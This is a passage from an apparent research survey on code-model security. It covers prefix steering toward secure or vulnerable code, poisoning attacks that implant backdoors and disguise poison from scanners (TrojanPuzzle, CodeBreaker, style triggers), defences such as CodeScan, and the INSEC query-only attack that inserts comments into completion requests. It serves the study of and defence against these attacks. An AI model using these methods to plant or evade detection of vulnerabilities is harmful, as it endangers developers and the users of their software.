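The main test used 18 scenarios adapted from Pearce and colleagues, two for each of the nine weaknesses. He and Vechev sampled 25 programs per scenario at a temperature of 0.4, discarded duplicates and programs that didn't compile, and ran CodeQL on the rest. They repeated this ten times. To measure correctness, they used the HumanEval problems. The results for CodeGen 2.7B were:

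| Version of the model | Secure programs | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.1% | 14.0% | 26.0% | 41.6% |
| With the secure prefix | 92.3% | 11.7% | 24.7% | 41.0% |
| With the vulnerable prefix | 36.8% | 12.5% | 24.0% | 39.8% |

The 59.1% is an average over scenarios with very different rates. The original model wrote no secure programs in one null pointer scenario and only secure programs in two other scenarios. With the secure prefix, the rate rose to about 48% in the null pointer scenario and from 28% to 100% in a cross-site scripting scenario. It fell from 91% to 80% in one scenario where a program must not use memory it has already released.

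The vulnerable prefix was just as uneven. It made nearly all the SQL injection programs insecure but left three scenarios at 100% secure, so its effectiveness as an attack depends on the weakness being targeted.

Temperature affected the hardened model more than the original. At 0.1, the security rate with the secure prefix reached 100% in all but two scenarios, because the prefix had made the secure option more probable. The original model's average barely changed. Lower temperatures made that model entirely secure in some scenarios and entirely insecure in others.

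He and Vechev count identical programs once, so these rates can differ from the share of insecure or secure suggestions a programmer would see. If a model writes the same insecure program 24 times and a secure one once, its score is 50%. Duplicates were common in some scenarios. In one that tests for reading beyond the end of an array, the original model's 25 samples contained about five distinct programs on average.

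An earlier version of the paper, which calls the method svGen, has weaker results. The generated code was secure 57% of the time by default, 82% with the secure prefix and 35% with the vulnerable one. The final version has better training data and samples at a lower temperature, but part of the improvement comes from a change in the test. The earlier version included a null pointer scenario whose prompt leads so directly to the flaw that every model failed it. The final version replaces it with a scenario on which the hardened model scores about 93%. With 18 scenarios, that change alone adds about five points to the model's average. It's reasonable to drop a test that can't distinguish between models, but doing so also removed a case in which steering failed completely.

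How well the prefixes preserve correctness depends on k. He and Vechev conclude that the scores closely match the original model's, with slight reductions in some cases. The secure prefix has a pass ratio of 0.99 at k = 100, but only 0.84 at k = 1, which is closer to how people use autocomplete. At that ratio, about one in six first-try successes is lost. The loss was smaller for the other two sizes of CodeGen, with ratios of about 0.9. The vulnerable prefix also has a ratio of about 0.9 at k = 1, so a user would have trouble detecting it from the quality of the code.

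Nobody ran the programs in the 92.3% to check whether they worked correctly. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, criticised earlier research for overlooking whether secure code is also correct, and warned of a false sense of security. This criticism is a little harsh on He and Vechev, who did measure correctness, but on separate tasks.

### New prompts, new models and new weaknesses

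He and Vechev reused Pearce and colleagues' variations on a single SQL injection prompt to see whether small changes would undo the steering. One variation included the insecure database function that had made 17 of Copilot's 18 completions vulnerable. The unmodified CodeGen's share of secure programs varied from prompt to prompt, as Copilot's had. With the secure prefix, all the programs were secure for every variation, while with the vulnerable prefix, no more than 1.6% were secure for any variation.

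This result is impressive but narrow, because SQL injection was the best-represented weakness in the earlier version's training data, at about half of the programs, and all the variations concern the same small task. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of scenarios in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* and found that rewriting the comments lowered the hardened model's security rate by up to 13 points.

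The method also worked on two other models, InCoder and SantaCoder, which had learned to fill gaps as well as to write from left to right. He and Vechev left out three C/C++ weaknesses here because SantaCoder's C code often failed to compile. Correctness held up well, and InCoder's pass@1 even rose slightly with the secure prefix, from 15.7% to 16.8%. But each model needed its own prefix, trained with access to that model's weights.

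Results on weaknesses absent from the training data were mixed. On four such weaknesses, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 53.4% to 77.1%, although the share fell by 19.9 points in a scenario about file permissions. On another 13, the share rose only from 49.1% to 57.3%, and most scenarios hardly changed.

One of the successes hints at what the prefix had learned. The secure prefix made the model more likely to load YAML data with `safe_load`, the safe alternative to the usual Python library's ordinary `load` function. `safe_load` never appears in the training data, but other functions whose names begin with "safe_" do, and He and Vechev think this is probably why the steering carried over. A preference for such names is useful wherever library authors follow the convention, but it won't help with a missing bounds check or any other flaw whose fix has no distinctive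 name.

### Who could attach a prefix

Even for the largest models in the study, the training took less than three hours and under 80 gigabytes of graphics memory. The method also needs access to the model while it runs, which is harder to get. A company that hosts its own model has that access and could attach the secure prefix for all its users. Anyone who runs an open model could do the same.

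He and Vechev describe several attackers who could use the vulnerable prefix. One could add it to an open model and distribute the result. A dishonest provider of code completion could attach it on its own servers. An attacker with no control over the victim's copy of a model, but who knows that the same model is public, could download it and train a prefix on that download. The attacker would then have to change the settings of the victim's requests, for instance by intercepting calls to the model, so that each one includes the prefix. This works only if the service accepts hidden states in requests, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't.

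Unlike Schuster and colleagues' poisoning, a prefix doesn't change the training data or weights. It also covers a wider range of flaws, including memory errors that take several lines of code to avoid. But it has to be present at every request, whereas poisoning builds the fault into the model.

### Running a model in reverse

Hajipour and colleagues started from a problem in testing closed models. The model turns a prompt x into code y, and the tester knows what kind of y to look for, such as programs with SQL injection, but not which x produces it. Pearce and colleagues dealt with this by writing 89 incomplete programs by hand, which is slow and covers only what a few people thought of.

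What the tester wants is the model's inverse, a procedure that starts from flawed code and returns prompts likely to precede it. Bayes' rule shows what a good answer looks like:

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

The best prompts make the flawed code likely (the first factor) and resemble what people write (the second). Nobody can calculate this directly for a closed model, because there are far too many possible prompts and the interface may not return probabilities.

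Hajipour and colleagues' approximation uses few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. Their examples illustrate a chosen weakness, and the model proposes new prompts that might come before it. The tester then has the model complete each proposed prompt on its own and checks the completions with CodeQL.

The second step leaves out the examples because, with them in the context, a flawed completion might just be a copy. Without them, the flaw comes from the model's own response to a plausible request. This step also filters out bad guesses, since a proposed prompt that doesn't lead to the weakness produces no finding. The method doesn't require access to the model's gradients or weights.

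### What the prompts found

Hajipour and colleagues collected 280 of these prompts, 200 for Python and 80 for C, into a public benchmark. On the benchmark's project page, they report results for ChatGPT, which is closed, and four open models. Each model completed every prompt five times at a temperature of 0.2, producing 1,000 Python programs and 400 C programs. CodeQL flagged 4,322 of the 7,000 programs.

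| Model | Flagged Python programs (of 1,000) | With one of ten main weaknesses | With other weaknesses only | Flagged C programs (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 544 | 520 | 24 | 203 |
| ChatGPT | 567 | 486 | 81 | 256 |
| Code Llama-13B | 588 | 509 | 79 | 252 |
| StarCoder-7B | 622 | 492 | 130 | 283 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 747 | 424 | 323 | 260 |

In Python, WizardCoder has by far the most flawed programs in total and CodeGen the fewest. Counting only the ten main weaknesses, WizardCoder has the fewest and CodeGen the most. WizardCoder's high total comes from 323 programs with flaws outside those ten. (This split assumes that a program with both kinds of flaw counts under the main one, which the published table does not make clear.) Longer and more complete programs may give the analyser more to flag. Because the ranking depends so much on which flaws are counted, it is a poor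 guide to which model is safer.

The same figures show how well prompts transfer between models. Transfer was nearly uniform for code injection, in which a program runs text from an outsider as code, with each of the five models producing between 50 and 53 vulnerable programs. It varied much more for SQL injection, where CodeGen produced 33 vulnerable programs, ChatGPT 23, StarCoder three and Code Llama one. A prompt that exposes a flaw in one model is therefore worth trying on another, though for some weaknesses it will usually fail.

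Models also often introduced weaknesses that the prompt was not designed to test. If the Python prompts are divided evenly among the ten main weaknesses, each weakness has 100 completions aimed at it. Every model produced more than 100 programs with cross-site scripting, up to 172 for CodeGen, so many of these must have come from prompts aimed at other weaknesses. This can happen because web code offers several chances to make a mistake.

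More than half of the completions were insecure, but comparing that rate with Pearce and colleagues' 40% means little. The benchmark's prompts were chosen for their tendency to lead to flaws, so the rates depend on the prompts as much as on the models. Without a matching set of ordinary prompts, we can't tell how much difference the selection made. The benchmark also uses CodeQL to identify insecure code, so it misses any weakness that CodeQL can't detect. He and Vechev, who also used CodeQL, found one official query that missed real flaws and another that flagged safe code.

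Hajipour and colleagues published the work as an IEEE conference paper in March 2024, and researchers still use the benchmark. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* that 75.9% of completions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model were secure, compared with 67.2% from a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama. The original results work out at 40% for the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama. The two Code Llamas differ in training as well as size, and Quan and colleagues concentrate on C and C++, so the higher figures aren't evidence that models have improved.

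### What each kind of access allows

A customer who finds with CodeLMSec that a closed model mishandles file paths can avoid using the model for that task, scan its output more carefully or complain to the vendor. Only the vendor can repair the model, by attaching a prefix like SVEN's or retraining it, and can then run the same prompts again to check the repair. Unlike a prefix, which is trained for one model, the 280 prompts are plain text and can also test later models from other companies.

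SVEN gives clearer evidence of cause. He and Vechev ran the same model on the same scenarios with and without the prefix, so the prefix must be responsible for the difference. CodeLMSec shows that the flaws exist in an unaltered model and that a person with no special access can find them automatically. Neither result implies the other. A model might be easy to steer toward insecure code and still write little of it without steering.

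Neither method works well for attacking the users of a commercial assistant. An attacker would have to get a prefix inside the provider's system. Anyone can send a CodeLMSec prompt, but the insecure code goes back to the sender, so an outsider gains nothing unless other programmers happen to write something similar. An attacker would need text that makes the model write insecure code in response to other people's requests, and Jenko and colleagues designed INSEC, a query-only attack, to find such text.

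## 2023 to 2026: Poisoned training data and how it is detected

In 2020, Schuster and colleagues made poisoned training files that contained insecure code in plain form, so a model developer might find and delete them before training. Since 2023, researchers have built poisoned data that survives this filtering, and detectors that examine the training data or the finished model.

### Getting past the scanner

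In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) first repeated the older attack on a newer model. For cross-site scripting, one rule in the static analyser Semgrep found every poisoned file. They then designed two attacks, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, whose poisoned files get past such analysers. TrojanPuzzle's files also get past a text search for the complete insecure snippet.

Here, too, the attacker only contributes files to public code, and someone else then fine-tunes a model on that code. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They did this separately for four weaknesses and tested each poisoned model on 40 prompts it hadn't seen. Their measure, attack@k, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the first k completions contains the intended flaw. They sampled at three temperatures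 and reported the highest rate.

| Attack | attack@10 | attack@50 | attack@10 with twice as many clean files | attack@10 on a 2.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised poison | 41.9% | 56.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

Covert, which gets past the analysers, worked about as well as undisguised poison. TrojanPuzzle's extra disguise halved the success rate at k = 10. A prompt counts as a success if even one of its ten completions contains the flaw, so these rates overstate how often a programmer who sees one suggestion at a time would encounter it. Some of the successes also can't be attributed to the poison, because the original model already wrote the path traversal flaw for 12.5% of the relevant prompts at k = 10, though it never wrote the cross-site scripting one.

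Cross-site scripting was the hardest flaw to implant. Aghakhani and colleagues think this is because the insecure call appears only seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for the path traversal call. If they're right, poisoning works best when it reinforces a pattern the model has already learned from ordinary code.

CodeBreaker, a 2024 attack, extended the disguise from the training files to the finished model's suggestions, so that static analysers and a reviewer based on GPT-4 would flag neither. This also makes it less effective for programmers to scan each suggestion themselves. However, the disguise works less well against a newer model. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, used CodeBreaker's methods to make 300 samples of disguised insecure code. On the half designed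 to fool GPT-4, GPT-4 found 12% of the flaws without a hint, while GPT-5 mini found about 95%. GPT-4's score is low partly because of that design, and the set contains no safe code, so the test can't show how often GPT-5 mini raises false alarms. Even so, the timing favours defenders, because an attacker has to commit to a disguise before training and, as Anthropic points out, defenders can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

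### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Under this assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. If an attack needs 0.1% of the training tokens, the attacker would have to supply 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

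Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. A hundred documents did not reliably poison the models, but 250 did at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

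They implanted a simple behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. A rise of 50 indicates clearly degraded text, and models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200. "Near-constant" still allows for some variation between models. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the smallest model ends with a rise of about 240 and the larger ones with rises of around 400 to 500, so the smallest was, if anything, the hardest to poison.

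Smaller experiments gave similar results for two other behaviours. One was switching from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. The other was complying with harmful requests, which Souly and colleagues implanted by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

None of these behaviours involves writing vulnerable code, and Anthropic says it's unclear whether the result holds for that. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a raw pretrained model, whereas they could reliably measure insecure code only after fine-tuning the model to write programs.

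The closest evidence on code is in the table above. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set but kept the same 160 poisoned files, TrojanPuzzle's success rate barely changed and the other attacks' rates fell by about six points. When they tripled the set for path traversal, TrojanPuzzle's best attack@10 stayed at 55%. These findings agree with the near-constant result, but they cover only a threefold range in fine-tuning, while Souly and colleagues tested a more than twentyfold range in pretraining.

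Poisoning a model to write vulnerable code may also take more documents than poisoning it to produce gibberish after a rare phrase. The model has learned little else that would compete with the gibberish. An insecure database call, however, has to displace a secure one in a setting the model knows well, and the difficulty with cross-site scripting suggests that this can be hard.

The backdoor must then survive the rest of training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors persist through the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also argues that getting any chosen document into a training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed. The finding makes poisoning of large code models more plausible, but 250 is not an estimate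 of how many documents such an attack would need.

### A trigger the victim already types

Attackers who poison a model publish the altered version themselves, so they don't depend on what a developer collects for training. But most backdoors still require someone to put the trigger in the victim's prompt.

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, avoid this by using a formatting habit as the trigger. Many programmers run an automatic formatter that lays out all their code according to one set of conventions, and the assistant receives that code as context. In a review of popular Python repositories on GitHub, 68% enforced a code style. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a secure coding assistant and then does nothing more. The training aims to maximise the sum

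P(vulnerable code | trigger style) + P(no vulnerability | any other style)

The second term keeps the model behaving normally for everyone else, including most people who might test it. The first round of training teaches the model to recognise styles in real code, and the second teaches it to associate one style with a chosen weakness.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the shares of completions with the targeted weakness were:

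| Weakness | Synthetic programs, trigger style | Relevant real code, trigger style | Relevant real code, no trigger | Random real code, trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
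| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The 95% rate for CWE-20 comes from programs that a language model wrote for the study. The rate stayed above 90% on real code for similar tasks but fell by about half on randomly chosen real code. SQL injection was much harder to implant.

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the vulnerable training examples and to count the vulnerable outputs. They argue that this avoids bias from mixing tools. It also means that the vulnerable code they counted is the kind CodeQL flags, so a company that runs CodeQL on its assistant's suggestions should catch most of it. CodeBreaker is more worrying when it comes to detection.

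The poisoned models lose more ordinary coding ability than the paper's summaries indicate. Tran and colleagues put the drop in pass@1 at under 5% in the abstract, under 6% in the introduction and 5.4% on average in the results. Their table of scores shows drops of 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points, averaging about 6.8 across five poisoned models and two benchmarks. The model poisoned for CWE-20 fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP, another set of Python problems, giving pass ratios of 0.94 and 0.92. Few programmers would notice such a loss in daily use, but running both benchmarks on the original and altered models would reveal it.

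Instructions to write secure code had almost no effect on the attack. For CWE-20, the rate was 94.9% with and without them. Further fine-tuning on 8,000 secure programs, tested on a smaller model, lowered the SQL injection rate from 72.4% to 60.2% but left CWE-20 at about 98%. SVEN, He and Vechev's method of steering with learned vectors, cut the vulnerability rate to about 20%, but mainly by breaking the code. The share of outputs that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

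*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead defends models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips, by using two versions of the request. A small model first reduces the request to its functional requirements, such as the width of a counter. The defence then compares the code model's next-token probabilities for the full and reduced requests. If they diverge sharply, it gives more weight to those for the reduced request. This lowered the average success rate of three known attacks from 89% to under 3%. The method depends on the trigger being in wording that the reduction removes, and Yang and colleagues argue that attackers have strong reasons to put it there. A trigger in the layout of the surrounding code doesn't meet that condition, and poison with no trigger leaves nothing to remove.

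### Why poison without a trigger is hard to find

A poisoned training example needn't contain any unusual feature. Suppose a clean example pairs a description, such as "look up a customer by name", with secure code. The attacker keeps the description and replaces the code with an insecure version that does the same job. The trained model then tends to write the flaw whenever a programmer asks for something similar. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this an identity trigger because the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

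Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested three detection methods on poisoned training data. Each training set had 1,200 Python examples, with 0% to 20% of them poisoned. The models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, are small by current standards.

The spectral-signature method, which Schuster and colleagues had also tried, scores each training example by how far its internal vector R(xᵢ) lies from the average R̄ along v, the direction of greatest variation:

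score(i) = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The method flags examples with high scores as possibly poisoned. If every poisoned example contains the same odd phrase, that phrase may push their vectors in a shared direction and give them high scores. Poisoned examples without such a trigger lack this shared signal, which makes them harder to detect. The problem is especially clear in Improta's setup, where the vector comes from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description. For a given trained model, the encoder produces the same vector for a description whether the attached code is secure or not, so the method can detect only incidental differences in which descriptions the attacker chose.

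Activation clustering can mistake clean examples for poisoned ones because its algorithm always splits the examples into two groups, even when the groups differ mainly in subject matter or length. On entirely clean data, the method wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of examples as poisoned, depending on the model and the clustering technique.

Improta scores the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that get flagged):

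F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. At 5%, spectral signatures scored between 0.07 and 0.19. These results may be somewhat unfair to both methods, because it isn't clear how well the models had learned the poison the detectors were supposed to find. Improta measured how closely the models' code matched reference answers but doesn't report how often the code was insecure.

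Static analysis, which looks at the code itself and so doesn't depend on a trigger, did best. With 60 poisoned examples among the 1,200, Semgrep caught 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones, for a precision of 0.30, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.40. At 20% poisoning, F1 rose to 0.70, but recall rose only to 0.62. Most of the gain came from precision, which improves almost automatically when there is more poison to find and less clean code to flag by mistake, so the higher F1 is little evidence of Semgrep's ability to recognise poison.

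At realistic poisoning rates, a scanner's precision would be very low. The TrojanPuzzle study used 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned. A scanner with the recall and false-alarm rate that Semgrep had at a 5% poisoning rate would flag about 93 of the poisoned files and 5,600 clean ones. The 67 poisoned files it missed are a bigger problem than the false alarms, because a developer with plenty of code might be willing to discard all 5,700 flagged files.

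If an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned files, though, an imperfect filter still has some value. If a filter removes 58% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to plant about 600. This assumes that the filter works equally well on the attacker's files, but attackers disguise poison to evade filters.

A developer who can't find the poison can try to repair the model. Aghakhani and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which Schuster and colleagues had also tried. On the path traversal models, they removed 4% of the units and trained for ten more rounds on 10,000 clean files. Covert's attack@10 fell from 77.5% to 52.5%. But continuing to fine-tune on the poisoned data, for ten rounds in total, lowered it to 50%, so much of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the pruning. The repair also depends on clean data.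 With ten poisoned files among the 10,000, three rounds of retraining did not reduce any of the attacks.

### Scanning a model through its outputs

These defences all need the training data, the weights or control over how the model generates text. A company that buys access to a hosted model has none of these. Shen and colleagues published BAIT in 2025 for general language models, and Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan for code models. Both are intended for outsiders who can only send queries.

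Both exploit a side effect of poisoning. Let the attacker's insecure snippet consist of tokens t₁ to tₙ. The probability that the model writes it after a prompt x is

P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ … tₙ | x, t₁)

Without the trigger, a backdoored model rarely starts the poisoned snippet. But because it has seen the snippet many times in training, it tends to write the rest once the first token is in place, and this can happen even without the trigger. A defender can therefore look for the snippet without guessing the trigger, by trying every possible first token and checking what the model writes next. This also works for poison that has no trigger.

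BAIT adds each candidate token to a set of clean prompts and looks for a continuation that the model strongly favours regardless of the prompt. Its score is the average probability of the continuation's tokens, so it needs an interface that returns probabilities. The method suits ordinary text, where a poisoned model repeats a fixed sentence. In code, the same flaw can appear with different variable and file names, so the outputs look less alike than they are. BAIT can also mistake harmless, repetitive code for an implanted snippet. For example, a model that has just written "month" may list the months the same way after every prompt.

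CodeScan compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens:

1. The defender names a weakness and supplies 20 clean prompts. Each is a real program cut off just before a security-relevant step that a normal model would complete safely.
2. CodeScan adds one candidate token to the end of every prompt and collects a completion of up to 60 tokens for each.
3. It removes comments, parses each line into a syntax tree, and replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Lines that differ only in those details now match.
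4. It groups the 20 completions by structure, one line at a time, and follows any group that clearly dominates. When the completions diverge, it keeps the code they had in common up to that point. A majority vote then restores the arguments, since a single argument can decide whether a call is safe.
5. A language model, GPT-5 mini in the main tests, judges whether the shared code contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. If not, the scan moves on to the next token.

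In step 4, a group dominates if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next group. Groups of 12, 4 and 4 pass this test. If no group passes, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes, where pᵢ is the share of completions in group i:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With K groups, H is highest when all groups are the same size, at log₂ K. CodeScan stops following a set of completions if H is more than 85% of that maximum, and otherwise follows the two largest groups. For groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1, H is 1.70 and the maximum is 2.32, a ratio of 73%, so CodeScan follows the groups of 9 and 8.

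### How well the scan worked

Yan and colleagues evaluated CodeScan on 117 models. The main comparison used 111 models with around 7 billion parameters, of which 84 were poisoned and 27 clean. The other six were backdoored and had 14 to 34 billion parameters. The attacks were undisguised poison, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and two versions of CodeBreaker, each with and without a trigger where possible. A detection counted only if the method also recovered code with the right weakness.

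| Method | F1, cross-site scripting | F1, disabled certificate checks | F1, exposure to all networks | False alarms on 27 clean models | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT plus GPT-5 mini | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini on all completions | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.0 hour |

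CodeScan's average F1 is about 0.98. It did far better than BAIT, even though Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the true first token of the attacker's snippet if it hadn't finished after six hours. When they gave both methods that token from the start, CodeScan recovered the snippet from 82 of the 84 poisoned models and BAIT from 36.

In the third row, GPT-5 mini received every set of completions with no structural comparison and did nearly as well, though this version received the same help as BAIT when time ran out. Much of CodeScan's accuracy therefore depends on the analyser, and most of its errors came from GPT-5 mini misreading broken or harmless code. The structural comparison mainly saves time and money by giving the language model much less to read. In the certificate cases that Yan and colleagues costed, it cut language-model fees from $2.68 to about two cents per scan.

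Two false alarms among 27 clean models is a rate of 7.4%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. The rate matters because poisoned models are surely much rarer among those people download than in the test, where they made up three-quarters of the 7-billion-parameter models. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models on a public hub are poisoned. A scanner that catches all ten and has a 7.4% false-alarm rate would also flag 73 clean ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. A company could use such a scan to decide which models to examine further, but not to accuse a supplier.

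Yan and colleagues also tested CodeScan against attackers who adapt. For one model and one weakness, they varied the amount of poison, down to about 0.2% of the fine-tuning data. CodeScan detected the attack at every tested level where the attack worked well. In another test, they gave a model three differently structured versions of the same flaw. CodeScan found two and missed the third, which rarely appeared even when the trigger was present.

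CodeScan's main limit is that the defender has to name each weakness in advance and supply suitable prompts, so a clean result means only that the scan found no sign of the listed weaknesses. The main tests covered three weaknesses, and Yan and colleagues report that the method also worked on two others. They defend naming weaknesses in advance as normal practice in security audits, which concentrate on a few serious and well-understood flaws. That is reasonable for the attacks they studied, but poisoning doesn't have to produce a recognised weakness. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's. An analyser that looks for security flaws would not flag that code.

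### What queries can prove

Queries can show that a model writes a particular flaw under particular conditions, but it is much harder to show that it never will. If 1,000 independent completions are all free of a flaw, the usual statistical bound puts its rate below about 0.3%, but this applies only to prompts like those tested and not to prompts that contain an unknown trigger. CodeScan partly avoids this problem by supplying the first token, so its negative results are more informative than those from ordinary testing. They still depend on the analyser being able to recognise the snippet.

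It's also hard to prove that a flaw came from poisoning. Yan and colleagues ran into this problem with their third weakness, in which a program accepts connections from every network instead of only the intended one. Their clean models often wrote a common form of this flaw, probably because it is widespread in tutorials and example code. The researchers set the analyser to ignore that form to avoid false alarms, which was safe because they had made the poison and knew that it looked different. A defender examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which insecure patterns to ignore, and if the poison reinforced a common pattern, the outputs alone might not reveal the poisoning.

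A link between an irrelevant feature of the prompt and insecure code doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. In the Poison with Style experiments, the unpoisoned model wrote path traversal flaws in 29.3% of synthetic tests without the trigger style and 15.7% of those with it. The two sets of prompts may have differed in other ways, but a model can also learn such associations from ordinary code. A tester who found a similar gap in a closed model could report that the model is less secure in some contexts, but would need more evidence to call it a backdoor.

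The best additional evidence is a comparison with a model that differs only in the suspect training, which is sometimes possible with open models. Tran and colleagues' altered Qwen model wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time on real code relevant to CWE-20 in the trigger style, compared with 3.4% for the original. Anyone who knew which model the attacker had started from could query both with the same prompts and trace the change to the later fine-tuning. They still couldn't tell whether the person who did the fine-tuning had planted the flaw or had unknowingly used poisoned data. For a closed model, usually only the vendor has the earlier versions and training records needed to make the comparison.

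## 2024 to 2025: The first query-only attack on commercial code completion

Outsiders rarely have a commercial model's weights or reliable access to its training data. *Practical Attacks against Black-box Code Completion Engines* (Jenko, He and colleagues, August 2024) described an attack that needs neither. The attack, INSEC, adds one short comment to the requests that an editor sends to a completion service, and the service then writes insecure code much more often. The first version of the paper covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, GitHub Copilot and two open models. The revised version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, added three more open models.

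Other researchers had already made code models fail by changing only their input. Jenko and colleagues point out that those attacks either assumed white-box access or ran a new, computationally intensive search for every request, so they don't suit attacking someone as they type code.

### The threat model

A completion engine G takes a request q, which consists of the code before and after the cursor, and returns a completion. The attacker supplies a function f that alters each request on its way to the service. The victim is then in effect using a different engine:

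G_adv(q) = G(f(q))

Nothing changes on the provider's side. The programmer sees the suggestion but not the altered request. For the attack to succeed, f has to meet three constraints:

- G_adv must have a high vulnerability rate on tasks where security is at stake.
- G_adv must write working code about as often as G does, which means a pass ratio near 1.
- f must add almost no delay or computing cost.

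INSEC meets the third constraint by fixing the comment in advance and adding it to every request, so the attacker's software never has to decide which requests are relevant to security. But this makes the second constraint harder to meet, because the comment is also added to requests unrelated to security, where it can only make the code worse.

The attacker has only black-box access to G and does not have its tokenizer. They need to choose a weakness beforehand, collect some tasks in which it could occur, and have a way to recognise it in G's output.

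### A search that needs only outputs

The attacker wants the short comment that most raises the vulnerability rate on requests they haven't seen. A white-box attacker could use gradients to guide the search. INSEC works without the weights, so it adds a candidate comment to a few practice tasks, samples completions and measures the share that contain the flaw. This share estimates the probability of a flawed completion, the same quantity a white-box attacker would use gradients to raise.

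The search keeps a pool of candidates. In each round, it makes randomly changed copies of them, scores the copies, and keeps the best of the old and new candidates. After a fixed number of rounds, it scores the remaining candidates on tasks it hasn't used before and returns the best one.

Rough scores are good enough because the search only has to rank candidates. If one comment leads to 20 insecure completions out of 64 and another leads to 40, the second is almost certainly better, even though neither count is accurate to within a few percentage points. But with many candidates, the top score is partly luck, so the final choice has to be based on scores from fresh tasks.

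Trial and error uses more queries than following a gradient, but the queries were cheap. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the most expensive search for one weakness used 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens, which cost $5.80 at the time. For the open models, Jenko and colleagues estimate about six hours of rented GPU time, or $6 to $12, so their headline figure of under $10 strictly holds only for the commercial model. The attacker pays once per weakness because the finished comment can be reused for every later request. These figures exclude the labour of preparing practice tasks and the cost of obtaining the victim's requests.

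It's less clear how much the search itself contributes. The pool doesn't start out entirely random, because Jenko and colleagues also designed candidates from general knowledge of each weakness. On StarCoder-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the starting candidates alone brought the vulnerability rate to about 50%, and the search then raised it further. The benefit depended on the weakness:

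- For a weak encryption key in Go, a starting candidate already made CodeLlama-7B write the flaw every time, and the search kept it unchanged.
- For a path traversal flaw in Python, the search raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate from 65% to 96%.
- For a miscalculated buffer size in C, no starting candidate got StarCoder-3B above 14%, and the search reached 63%.

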